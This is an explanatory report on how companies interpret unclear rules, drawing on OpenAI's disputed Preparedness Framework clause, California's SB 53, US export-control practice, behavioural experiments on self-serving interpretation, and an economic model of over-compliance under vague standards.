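# How companies interpret unclear rules, and what that means for AI developers' safety obligations

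## What makes an obligation unclear, and who decides what it means

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI's own published safety rules required special safeguards for any model at that level, and that OpenAI appeared to have released this one without them. According to Beatrice Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI read the same clause as requiring the safeguards only for a model that can also work alone over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

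Rules and commitments rarely settle every case in advance, so the companies bound by them decide what the unsettled parts require, usually before anyone else does and often in private. In this report, a company's interpretive latitude is the range of readings it can defend in good faith, and the narrow reading is the one in that range that requires the least of it. How companies use this latitude is an old question in regulation, and it now applies to AI developers because some governments have begun to give legal force to safety promises that the developers wrote for themselves.

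### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the reader has to pick one. One example is the disputed clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, which comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, one column of the table lists what OpenAI must do, including safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". The neighbouring column describes the risk and includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Those words could limit the requirement to models that can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, or they could simply explain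 one danger among several. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, and said it had meant the limited version, but critics denied that the wording had a second meaning.

Vague wording has one meaning but no precise boundary. "Large-scale internal deployment" is an example. Five researchers trying out a model for an afternoon do not count, and a whole company using it every day does. Between these are cases where informed people could still disagree even if they knew every fact about who used the model and how. Much of the framework depends on phrases like this. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives a rough threshold for severe harm (death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in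 damage), but how far the risk must be reduced remains a matter of judgement.

A gap is a case the drafters did not provide for, usually because they did not foresee it. US controls on advanced AI chips developed largely around physical shipments of hardware, but a company in China that rents time on the same chips in a third country's data centre receives no shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, issued a rule in November 2026 to deal with such arrangements. Its press release said that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use the chips remotely (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new licence requirement covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters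 in China and certain other countries. The argument is now about what counts as significant.

Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps each leave a company with a different choice. If a rule is ambiguous, the company chooses between two readings, and the drafter can settle the question with one sentence. If a term is vague, the company chooses a point on a scale, and a clarifying sentence will often change which cases are unclear but still leave some unclear. If the rule has a gap, the company can read it narrowly as imposing no obligation at all.

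### Bright-line rules and standards

Drafters can choose how much of an obligation's meaning to settle in advance. A bright-line rule, such as "do not exceed 100 kilometres an hour", ties the obligation to a number or another definite fact. A standard, such as "drive at a safe speed", states the obligation as a quality like "safe", "reasonable" or "adequate" and leaves someone to judge each case. A driver knows before setting out what the numerical limit requires, but can be certain what counts as a safe speed only once a court has ruled.

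Standards are vague on purpose, but bright-line rules can also be unclear. In guidance last amended in October 2023, BIS told foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to be wary of certain orders from companies headquartered in China if the product would contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS had to add a note on how to count the transistors. A foundry may multiply the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the chip, which can overstate the total, and may rely on the result if it falls below the threshold. In close cases, it may use design software to make a better estimate. Where one package combines several smaller chips, the foundry counts only the transistors on the chips it is responsible for.

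An obligation's trigger is the condition that brings it into force. In OpenAI's framework, the trigger is a broad standard applied using numerical thresholds. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which no single test can measure. OpenAI therefore chose three benchmarks, set a threshold on each, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High once it had passed all three, while acknowledging in the system card that it could not be certain the model had the capability. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI had no robust test or settled threshold, so it relied on substitute measures and concluded that the extra safeguards did not apply. In the same document, OpenAI thus resolved its doubt about cybersecurity cautiously, but resolved its doubt about autonomy in the way that required less of it.

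### Four kinds of obligation on AI developers

Besides the wording, it matters who wrote an obligation and who can tell the company that it has misread it.

| Kind of obligation | Who writes it | Who interprets it first | Who can overrule that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | A legislature or a government agency | The company | The enforcing agency, and then the courts |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often together with a government | The company | As a rule nobody with legal power; critics can protest |
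| The company's own safety framework | The company | Its staff and internal committees | Its leadership and board |
| A safety framework that a law makes binding | The company | The company | A public enforcer, and then the courts |

The company comes first in every row because it has to act before anyone can judge what it did. Who comes next varies a great deal. When seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, including one to test their models before release, they did not give any court the power to decide how much testing was enough. A safety framework is usually more detailed than a pledge, but company insiders interpret it. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board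 oversees those decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, belongs in the last row. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan reported that the state's attorney general can seek penalties that may run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as very low. In his account, a developer adopts a plan of its choice, may change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. The arrangement is odd because the developer still writes the plan, interprets it first and may amend it, but an outsider can now argue in court that the developer misinterpreted it.

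### How US export controls work

SB 53 is too new to have much of a record, but US export controls have a long one and need some explanation.

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (civilian products that also have military uses), some military items, and certain activities of Americans. They also apply to later shipments from one foreign country to another. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The exporter checks the item against the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and a technical description. Exporters usually classify their own items, so a company's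 engineers and lawyers decide whether its product fits an official description.

To check the recipient, an exporter consults several public lists. The best known, BIS's *Entity List*, names foreign people, companies and organisations that the US government regards as a national security concern. BIS (2025) explains in its FAQs that for some listed parties it refuses licences for everything under the EAR, while for others the restrictions cover fewer goods, so an exporter has to check each entry.

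Liability often depends on what the exporter knew, and the EAR use a standard for knowledge. Under BIS (2024) guidance to industry, knowledge includes not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or its wilful avoidance of them.

The BIS guidance that contains the transistor count also describes how a company should behave under this standard. A company that sees nothing odd may take its customer's word and has no duty to investigate unless the EAR expressly require it. But it has to ask questions if it sees what BIS calls a red flag, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a buyer turning down the routine training that goes with a machine. If the answers do not explain the red flag and the company ships anyway, it runs the risk of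 having had "knowledge" in the legal sense. A company cannot protect itself by "self-blinding", for example by instructing sales staff to steer customers away from discussing how they will use the product. BIS warns against this and usually counts such a policy against the company. What one employee knows may count as the knowledge of the whole firm.

### Which official answers a company can rely on

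Under the EAR, BIS is the only agency responsible for determining whether the regulations cover an item and what licence the item needs. But BIS gives its answers in several forms, which differ a good deal in legal force.

A company can write to BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the EAR apply to its case or on whether a planned sale needs a licence and would be likely to get one. BIS has 30 calendar days to reply, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Under section 748.3 of the EAR, as BIS publishes it, a favourable answer about a licence does not bind BIS to issue one. The opinion covers only BIS's reading of its own regulations, so a company cannot use it to show that another agency has no authority over the product. Nothing in the section entitles a second company with similar facts to rely on the opinion.

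Other companies may never see an advisory opinion. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page lists 40 that the agency selected for their general interest, some with names removed. They run from 2003 to 2023, and only four are later than 2014. Published opinions also go out of date. On an archived copy of the list from 2020, BIS marked a July 2009 opinion as superseded by a rule change that December. An advisory opinion is therefore most useful to the company that asked for it, mainly as evidence of what BIS thought at the time.

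FAQs are addressed to everyone, but they carry less weight. BIS warns on its *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* page that the information creates no rights enforceable in administrative, civil or criminal proceedings. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) called the FAQs on advanced chips informative but not binding and advised companies to confirm an answer with BIS before relying on it.

BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for stated exports. The letter is legally binding, but only on its recipient. A recipient that ships without the licence violates the EAR, while a competitor without a letter may keep selling unless another part of the regulations forbids it. BIS also sends milder "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a customer may have passed on earlier purchases illegally. These letters impose no licence requirement, but they make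 the company aware of the risk. If the company ships without resolving the suspicion, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor in any later case.

An agency can also make an obligation unclear by announcing that it will not enforce a rule. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced AI models. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was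 itself a rule of the kind that an agency must submit to Congress before it takes effect. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring an export case. A company that had exported without a licence could therefore argue that it had relied on the press release, but it had no guarantee that this would protect it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), BIS did not reverse the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so for about eighteen months the official text contained requirements that officials had said they would not enforce.

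Finally, regulators give rules meaning after the fact through penalties. BIS's *Penalties* page lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, and an administrative maximum, as of January 2025, of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from all trade under the EAR. Lawyers study other companies' settlements for hints about how BIS reads its rules, but a settlement binds only its parties, and BIS warns in its penalty guidelines that nobody is entitled to the terms someone else obtained.

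BIS acknowledges in the guidelines that many violations result from "good-faith misinterpretation", and that it frequently closes such cases with a no-action letter or a warning if there are no aggravating factors. In more serious cases that are still not "egregious", the base penalty is at most half the value of the transaction if the company reports itself, and at most the full value if it does not. BIS responds more severely if the company had notice that its conduct was unlawful or if senior managers knew of the conduct. Real doubt about what a rule means therefore gives a company a partial defence, which it loses if it asks BIS and gets an unfavourable answer. This is a reason not to ask, but not a decisive one, because BIS also gives credit for a working compliance programme, and avoiding the question can look like deliberate ignorance.

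### The comparison with AI, and four views of what companies do

Export controls are a useful comparison for AI developers' safety obligations. Exporters, like AI developers, apply the rules to their own products before any official sees the case, and in both fields the products are technical and change faster than the rules. BIS also answers questions in writing and punishes some wrong guesses about what the rules mean, so one can sometimes trace what a company asked, what BIS replied and what the company did next. The main difference is that BIS writes the EAR, whereas a developer writes its own safety framework.

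There are four main views of how companies treat unclear obligations. The first is that they exploit vagueness, because the narrow reading is cheaper and a company that can defend it in good faith has little to fear. The second is that uncertainty makes companies careful, even to the point of over-compliance, which means doing more than an obligation requires because its limits are uncertain. The third, held by sceptics about precise drafting, is that a bright-line rule encourages companies to design to the line, changing a product or an arrangement so that it falls just outside the rule. The fourth is that the wording matters less than later guidance and enforcement, from which companies learn what officials will accept.

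Much of the disagreement is about the consequences of a mistake. The export rules give some support to both of the opposed views, since a good-faith error may lead to a warning letter while a grave violation can end a company's export business. It also matters whether anyone outside the company will see and contest its reading, and whether the company can get an official answer before it has to act. The dispute over bright lines is about whether replacing a standard with a number eliminates the effort companies put into arguing about the standard or shifts it to redesigning the product. Those who think guidance settles what rules mean have to explain why companies would follow FAQs that bind neither them nor BIS.

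## The view that companies read unclear obligations narrowly

On this view, even fairly honest people favour the reading of a rule that suits them, and working in a company gives them more reason to do so and fewer chances to notice. The legal scholars Feldman and Smith (2013) set out the psychological side of the argument in *Behavioral Equity*. They argue that good people also get round the law, often without fully realising it, because they can persuade themselves that it permits what they want to do. Unclear law gives such people room to read their duties narrowly, which Feldman and Smith call a "minimal interpretation". Economists had mostly assumed that unclear law frightens people into obeying, and that the people who look for loopholes are bad.

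### From a launch date to a narrow reading

Suppose an AI developer has promised "adequate" testing before it releases a model. Its full set of tests takes six weeks, but its sales staff have told customers to expect the model in three. The full set would certainly be adequate. A shorter set covering the main dangers might also be adequate, as might reusing the previous model's results if the new model differs little. The developer can defend several readings of "adequate" and has a commercial reason to prefer the one that requires the least testing.

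An executive now asks a lawyer, whose task depends on how the question is worded. To answer "What does 'adequate' most plausibly mean here?", the lawyer has to compare readings, but to answer "Could we defend three weeks?", the lawyer needs only one decent argument, and a competent lawyer can nearly always find one for a word this vague. The lawyer therefore replies that three weeks is arguable. By the time that reply reaches the product team, it may have become "legal has approved it", although nobody decided that three weeks was the best reading.

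Competition adds pressure to read the promise narrowly. If a competitor with a similar promise tests for three weeks, a developer that takes six loses customers. It can also justify cutting its own testing by citing the competitor as evidence of what the industry considers adequate. Even the fear that a rival will test for less time may be enough to make a developer do the same. When the model comes out, the public sees a statement that testing was adequate, but not the six-week plan or the interpretations the company rejected. Nobody objects, and three weeks becomes the precedent for the next model.

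This view is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to lie. That also makes it hard to check in real companies, since most of what it describes happens in private. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory studies.

### Experiments on convenient ignorance

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between taking $6 and giving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. When deciders could see all the payoffs, 74% chose the even split. In another version, they saw only their own payoffs. A coin toss had already determined whether the $6 option gave the stranger $1 or $5, and deciders could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44% didn't. When the $6 option did give the stranger only $1, just 37% of deciders in this version chose the even split. The researchers concluded that many people act fairly mainly because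 they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

People might also skip a button out of laziness or impatience. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders that took equal effort to open, one showing the stranger's payoffs and one hiding them. They also kept even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The experiment had 54 students, half of them deciders. Fair choices in the conflict game fell from 78% to 22%. About half the deciders opened the folder that hid the payoffs, and all of those took the larger payment.

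That sample was tiny, but larger samples have shown the same effect, though a smaller one. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they were given it, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

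How often people stay ignorant depends heavily on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies in which the share of people who did so ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when people saw the information unless they chose to hide it. Researchers found no effect in some Norwegian samples, and some of the ignorance elsewhere may be inattention.

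These experiments, though, are about avoiding facts, not interpreting words. A decider who doesn't press the button is most like an exporter who avoids asking what a customer will do with the goods, which BIS warns against as "self-blinding." An AI developer would do something similar if it delayed a test because a bad result would require it to apply safeguards.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another of the 2007 experiments, in which two people chose at the same time and a third did badly only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone. This setup is closer to how a company decides, because a narrow reading often needs both a lawyer to call it arguable and an executive to adopt it, and each can regard the other as the safeguard.

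### Experiments on vague information and vague duties

People find it easier to justify a self-serving claim when the facts are uncertain, which psychologists call elastic justification. A builder who expects a job to take between four and ten weeks can promise four with an easier conscience than one who expects exactly seven. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) reports four experiments on people passing on uncertain information that only they held. Their motives affected what they reported, but they did not simply say whatever benefited them most. The vagueness of the information limited how much they distorted it, even when the costs and benefits of misreporting stayed the same. If the same is true of obligations, a drafter who narrows the range of defensible readings will change behaviour without raising any penalty.

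Feldman has directly tested how people interpret their duties. In *Designing to Avoid Ordinary Unethicality*, an interview with Nussbaum, he described an experiment in which participants agreed to answer twenty questions, choosing a "reasonable" mixture of hard and easy ones. Their pay depended only on correct answers, so choosing easy questions was more profitable. Some participants earned one shekel for each correct answer. Others started with twenty shekels and lost one for each mistake, so the same score earned the same money in both groups. The first group chose about seven hard questions and the second about three, and both could feel that they had kept the agreement. *Reference points and contractual choices* (Feldman, Schurr and Teichman, 2013) reports four experiments on contract duties, two of them with real payoffs. In all four, people read their duties more selfishly when they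 stood to lose than when they stood to gain. A developer that has already announced a release date probably sees delay as a loss.

Those results do not separate the effect of vague law from that of weak enforcement, which Feldman and Teichman (2009) tried to do in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* They gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical situation with the same expected penalty. In some versions it was unclear what the law required, and in others the law was clear but the authorities might not enforce it. Students were less inclined to comply when the law's meaning was in doubt. They reported only what they would do, but the comparison is good because someone who weighed only the expected penalty should have treated the versions alike.

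There is also some evidence that pressure from rivals matters. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards produced similar compliance when people didn't know what others did. When people did know, compliance depended on whether the law was a rule or a standard, and a norm of breaking the law had a much greater effect than a norm of keeping it. By analogy, one company's narrow reading should spread more easily than another's careful one. A related reason, from *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, is that people can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

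*Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1996) reports the experiment most like corporate practice. The researchers asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, meaning one that flattered its accounts. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". Under the accounting standard given to some auditors, a yes would justify the aggressive method, while under the standard given to others it would justify the conservative one. When the client posed a moderate risk to the auditors, they allowed aggressive reporting and read the phrase in whichever way supported it. When the risk was high, they required conservative reporting and again read the phrase to match. Professional training did not stop the auditors' interests from driving their interpretation, but those interests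 favored caution when the risk was high.

### Creative compliance and visible procedures

Two sociologists of law, working outside the laboratory, have done much to shape this view. Doreen McBarnet, who studied tax and company finance in Britain, used the term "creative compliance" for arrangements that satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, until 1989 British law counted a firm as a subsidiary mainly if the parent held more than half its equity shares or controlled who sat on its board. A company could keep borrowing out of its group accounts by putting the debt in a firm it owned exactly half of and giving its own directors there more votes than the others. It then controlled the firm without having to report it as a subsidiary. In McBarnet's account, the lawyers and accountants who build such schemes treat the law as material to work with and do not think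 of themselves as breaking it.

This is good evidence of motive, but it does not show that vagueness is to blame, since the scheme depended on an exact definition. McBarnet's work supports the claim that companies look for the cheapest position they can defend, however a rule is worded.

Lauren Edelman studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as the way to comply, and in time judges accepted them as signs of compliance. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations subject to the law helped decide what it meant. In 2011 Edelman and four co-authors published an analysis of 1,024 federal employment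 discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of such procedures without examining whether they worked.

An employer that staffs a whole office spends more than it has to, but it has narrowed its duty from how it treats people to what procedures it has. The court decisions do not show how much discrimination continued despite the procedures, and some of the procedures presumably helped. But the argument applies easily to AI developers, which also respond to broad duties by forming committees and publishing reports. A judge could give a developer credit because its safety committee met, without asking whether the committee could have stopped a release.

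### Whether companies behave like people in experiments

One objection is that companies may not read rules the way a student with six dollars at stake does. Companies employ lawyers and compliance staff, including some whose job is to say no. Companies also deal with the same regulator for decades, and they may lose more from a reading that fails than the sale was worth.

Defenders of the view reply that it already accounts for lawyers, who answer the question the executive chose to ask. Expertise doesn't make people immune to influence either. Feldman, Schurr and Teichman found in *Anchoring Legal Standards* that experienced lawyers, as well as students, read a vague norm differently after seeing an anchor, a reference point that pulls later judgements towards it. This is a bias, though not a selfish one. And a company's reputation suffers only if someone finds out how it read the rule.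 These replies are persuasive about readings that stay private, but much weaker where an inspector regularly asks to see the reasoning.

Vague wording does not always produce worse behaviour. According to *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, earlier research found less aggressive accounts under less precise standards, the opposite of what the view predicts. The paper's own results followed that pattern when the people preparing the accounts had short-term incentives. When they had long-term incentives, the pattern reversed, and imprecise standards went with higher reported income.

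Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, also found a benefit in uncertainty. They asked a representative panel of Israelis about hiring arrangements that might spare them an employer's legal duties. Respondents said this advantage would influence them less when it was uncertain whether the law would grant it. They still expected it to influence other people, so they may have described themselves too favorably. Feldman and Smith accept that precision has a drawback. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which workers produced less when an employer set a minimum than when the employer let them choose the amount, apparently because they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

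Self-interest alone also does not explain why companies in the same position read a rule differently. The disk-drive maker Seagate kept selling to the Chinese company Huawei under a 2020 export rule after its competitors had stopped, though those competitors presumably wanted the sales just as much.

Finally, the narrow reading may be correct. Drafters often limit an obligation deliberately, because a broader one would stop harmless activity or would not have won enough votes. Courts in many countries resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, on the ground that people deserve fair warning. An exporter that reads an export control too broadly gives up sales that the agency never meant to prevent. The reply is that these reasons justify some narrow readings but not a habit of choosing them. Companies that read honestly should sometimes conclude that an unclear obligation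 requires the more expensive option. Outsiders can seldom check whether they do, because careful readings rarely make news and some narrow ones go unnoticed.

### Telling a self-serving reading from an honest one

An honest reader and a self-interested one can interpret an obligation the same way, so the interpretation alone seldom shows whether a company is acting in good faith. When the company adopted it is more useful evidence. A company that wrote down that "large-scale" use meant more than a thousand users a year before it had any product near that number has better evidence of good faith than one that chose the same figure in the week of a launch. OpenAI has said it always meant the limited version of its autonomy clause, and dated drafts could support or undermine that claim. Timing proves less when the company wrote the obligation itself, because its drafters may have left the wording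 loose, expecting to need room later.

Another check, borrowed from the auditor experiment, is whether the company keeps to its reading when that reading costs it money. A data-centre firm is choosing its reading to suit the result it wants if it argues that a certain amount of computing power is not "significant" when it hopes to rent that amount to a restricted customer, but calls the same amount significant when it complains to BIS about a competitor.

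Internal advice can be the most revealing evidence of whether a company read a rule in good faith. Competent people disagree, so a memo from an engineer or lawyer who favoured the broader reading does not prove bad faith. It matters more whether the decision-makers answered the memo or looked for a lawyer who would disagree with it, and whether they had asked what the words meant or only what they could defend. Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice from disclosure, usually keeps such papers private, so outsiders tend to see them only if the company waives that protection or somebody leaks them.

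Without such papers, outsiders can still ask uninvolved lawyers, ideally without telling them which answer the company wants. The wording of the question also matters. Research quoted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ. of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) found that people who simply interpret a statute tend to follow their policy preferences, but are less biased when they consider how others would read it.

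Lawyers will disagree about what an unclear obligation requires. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* describes an experiment in which 215 law students estimated how a court would decide four cases. Their estimates closely followed their own opinions of each case, which the paper attributes to limited knowledge of the legal standard rather than bias. A company can therefore be sincerely confident in a reading that almost nobody shares. One such reading proves little, but a long series of them, all in the company's favour, is hard to explain as honest error, because some honest errors would have cost the company money.

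## The view that uncertainty makes companies more careful

A company that doesn't know exactly what an obligation requires may do extra, because doing too much is better for it than falling short. Someone who doesn't know how long the airport queue will be leaves home early for the same reason, since waiting at the gate is much better than missing the flight.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee developed this idea into a theory. They published it first in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), a law review article, and then in mathematical form in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that became a journal article in 1986. The theory assumes a company that wants only to maximise its profit and has no special dislike of risk. When the law is uncertain,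 the company might do too little and escape punishment, which makes care less worthwhile. But each extra bit of care also lowers the chance that a court will find the company at fault, and if that finding is expensive, the company may do more than the law turns out to require.

### Mild doubt and great doubt

Numbers help to show which effect wins. Suppose a company must do "adequate" testing and will learn only afterwards how much a court considers adequate. Call its effort x, measured in money, and call the expected penalty for falling short D. D is the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection, so a sanction of 1,700 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives D = 170. The company chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

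x + D · P(required level exceeds x)

P means "the probability that". Suppose also that the company's guesses about the required level form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The vaguer the rule, the larger σ is. Another unit of effort pays for itself as long as it reduces the expected penalty by more than one unit, so the best positive effort is

x* = μ + σ√(2 ln(D/(σ√(2π))))

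where ln is the natural logarithm. Calfee and Craswell analyse the fixed penalty more generally, without assuming a bell curve. With one, a company that makes a serious effort always aims above μ, the likeliest requirement. But it also has to compare the cost of that effort with the cost of doing nothing. With μ = 100 and D = 170, the comparison comes out like this:

| σ | Best positive effort | Total expected cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the company does |
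|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 170 | Exactly what the rule requires |
| 10 | 120 | 124 | 170 | Over-complies |
| 25 | 135 | 149 | 170 | Over-complies by more |
| 40 | 141 | 167 | 169 | Over-complies, but only just |
| 50 | 139 | 176 | 166 | Nothing |

When σ is 10, a company that raises its effort from 100 to 110 cuts its chance of falling short from 50% to about 16%. It spends 10 and saves 58 in expected penalties. The next 10 units save another 23, and the 10 after those save less than 4, so the company stops at about 120.

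When σ is 50, the same reduction from 50% to 16% takes 50 units of effort instead of 10. The first units of effort bring even less benefit. Going from no effort to 10 saves the company only about 2, because 10 would almost certainly still be too little. The company has to make a great deal of effort before the risk falls much, and even then a substantial risk remains. As σ rises from 41 to 42, the company's effort drops from about 141 to zero.

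Weaker enforcement can have the same effect even when the rule is fairly clear. If the chance of detection falls from 10% to 7%, D falls to 119, and a company with σ = 10 switches from an effort of 120 to none. A very large penalty has the opposite effect. With D = 1,000, even a company with σ = 50 makes an effort of about 202, twice the most likely requirement.

The general pattern does not depend on these figures. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) proved that under ordinary negligence law, where a careless firm pays for the harm it causes, firms take too much care when uncertainty is small enough and too little when it is large enough. Its example of small uncertainty was car accidents, where courts have long experience, and its example of large uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. It also proved that firms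 take too little care when additional care is expensive enough. Advanced AI could easily meet both conditions for too little care.

A laboratory experiment by Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, gives this view some support. Participants over-complied when the required level was slightly unpredictable and under-complied when it was highly unpredictable. Even the smallest variation made individual choices erratic. However, participants saw their possible payoffs in numbers and on a graph, and company lawyers don't have that information. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, also point out that such an abstract set-up could represent almost any uncertainty, including doubt about the facts.

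### Why the penalty must start high

Uncertainty leads companies to over-comply only if one that falls just short must pay much more than one that just complies. In the example, the penalty jumps from zero to its full amount as soon as a company falls short, so a safety margin is worth the cost. Calfee and Craswell show that if the penalty instead starts at zero and rises with the harm caused by the shortfall, uncertainty can only reduce care.

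*Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) retells an example in which the legal scholar Marcel Kahan used the fence around a cricket ground to make the same point. Suppose the best height is ten feet, because an eleventh foot would cost more than the injuries it prevented, but the courts mistakenly require eleven. An owner who builds a ten-foot fence is liable only for injuries from balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped. Paying for those injuries is cheaper than building the extra foot, so the owner builds only ten feet.

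Schwartz replies that courts often can't separate the harm in this way. If a speeding driver hits someone, nobody may know whether a slower driver would have avoided the accident, so the speeding driver usually pays for all the harm. A developer that tested too little might be in the same position if its model later helped someone cause a disaster. But regulators often make the jump in penalties smaller. BIS, for example, is lenient towards exporters who misinterpret its rules in good faith, so exporters have less reason to leave a margin for error.

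The argument also assumes that a company can adjust its compliance by small amounts. Some economists instead treat compliance as a yes-or-no decision. In that case, legal mistakes in either direction make compliance less attractive, because the company might be punished even if it complies and might escape punishment even if it doesn't. A developer can change the length of a testing programme by a day, but whether to apply a whole set of safeguards before a launch is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so the argument that uncertainty makes companies more careful is weaker there.

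### Banks and exporters that go beyond the law

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from banks. Regulators expect banks to keep out money launderers and people under sanctions, and many respond by "de-risking", or dropping whole groups of customers instead of assessing them individually. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed banks near the Mexican border about money-laundering rules. It estimated that 80% of them (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew extra attention from regulators. CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported another survey, in which 79% of respondents used de-risking to manage their exposure to sanctions.

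Sanctions have led companies to refuse to do business with entire countries. The Caesar Act, a US law, allowed broad penalties on foreign companies dealing with Syria, and Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) described it as a major source of uncertainty. Banks, investors and other companies had avoided Syria altogether, and the centre expected the law's repeal to make business there possible but not automatic. Banks also hold back or refuse transfers for humanitarian work when the rules are complex and ambiguous, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers*.

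Banks face incentives like those in the example with the very large penalty. Mondaq's *Weaponizing Global Banking* argues that regulators punish missed risks severely and excessive caution hardly at all. A bank loses little by turning away a small charity or a shop that sends money abroad, but it could lose billions by accepting the wrong customer. Banks may also overestimate the danger. Most people Caritas (2023) interviewed for its study of sanctions and aid work said humanitarian organisations had rarely faced legal consequences, yet the few known cases had made banks, suppliers and donors more cautious.

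It is much less certain that vague rules cause de-risking. Thomson Reuters reported that a 2023 US Treasury study found profitability was the main reason, with unclear regulatory expectations among several others. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) objected that the Treasury had recorded banks' complaints about uncertainty but given them too little weight in its explanation. The two explanations overlap, because a customer who needs expensive checks is less profitable, but checks cost money even when the rules are clear. The law firm Pinsent Masons described a United Nations warning that some banks block every transaction with a sanctioned country, including those a humanitarian exemption permits. A clearer exemption might change little if a bank does not think the customer is worth checking.

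De-risking is also an unusual kind of care, because a bank that closes every account linked to a country has not become better at spotting criminals and may have stopped looking for them. The company in Calfee and Craswell's model chooses how carefully to carry on an activity, whereas the bank gives up the activity. An AI developer could likewise withhold a product from one country without testing it more thoroughly for the others.

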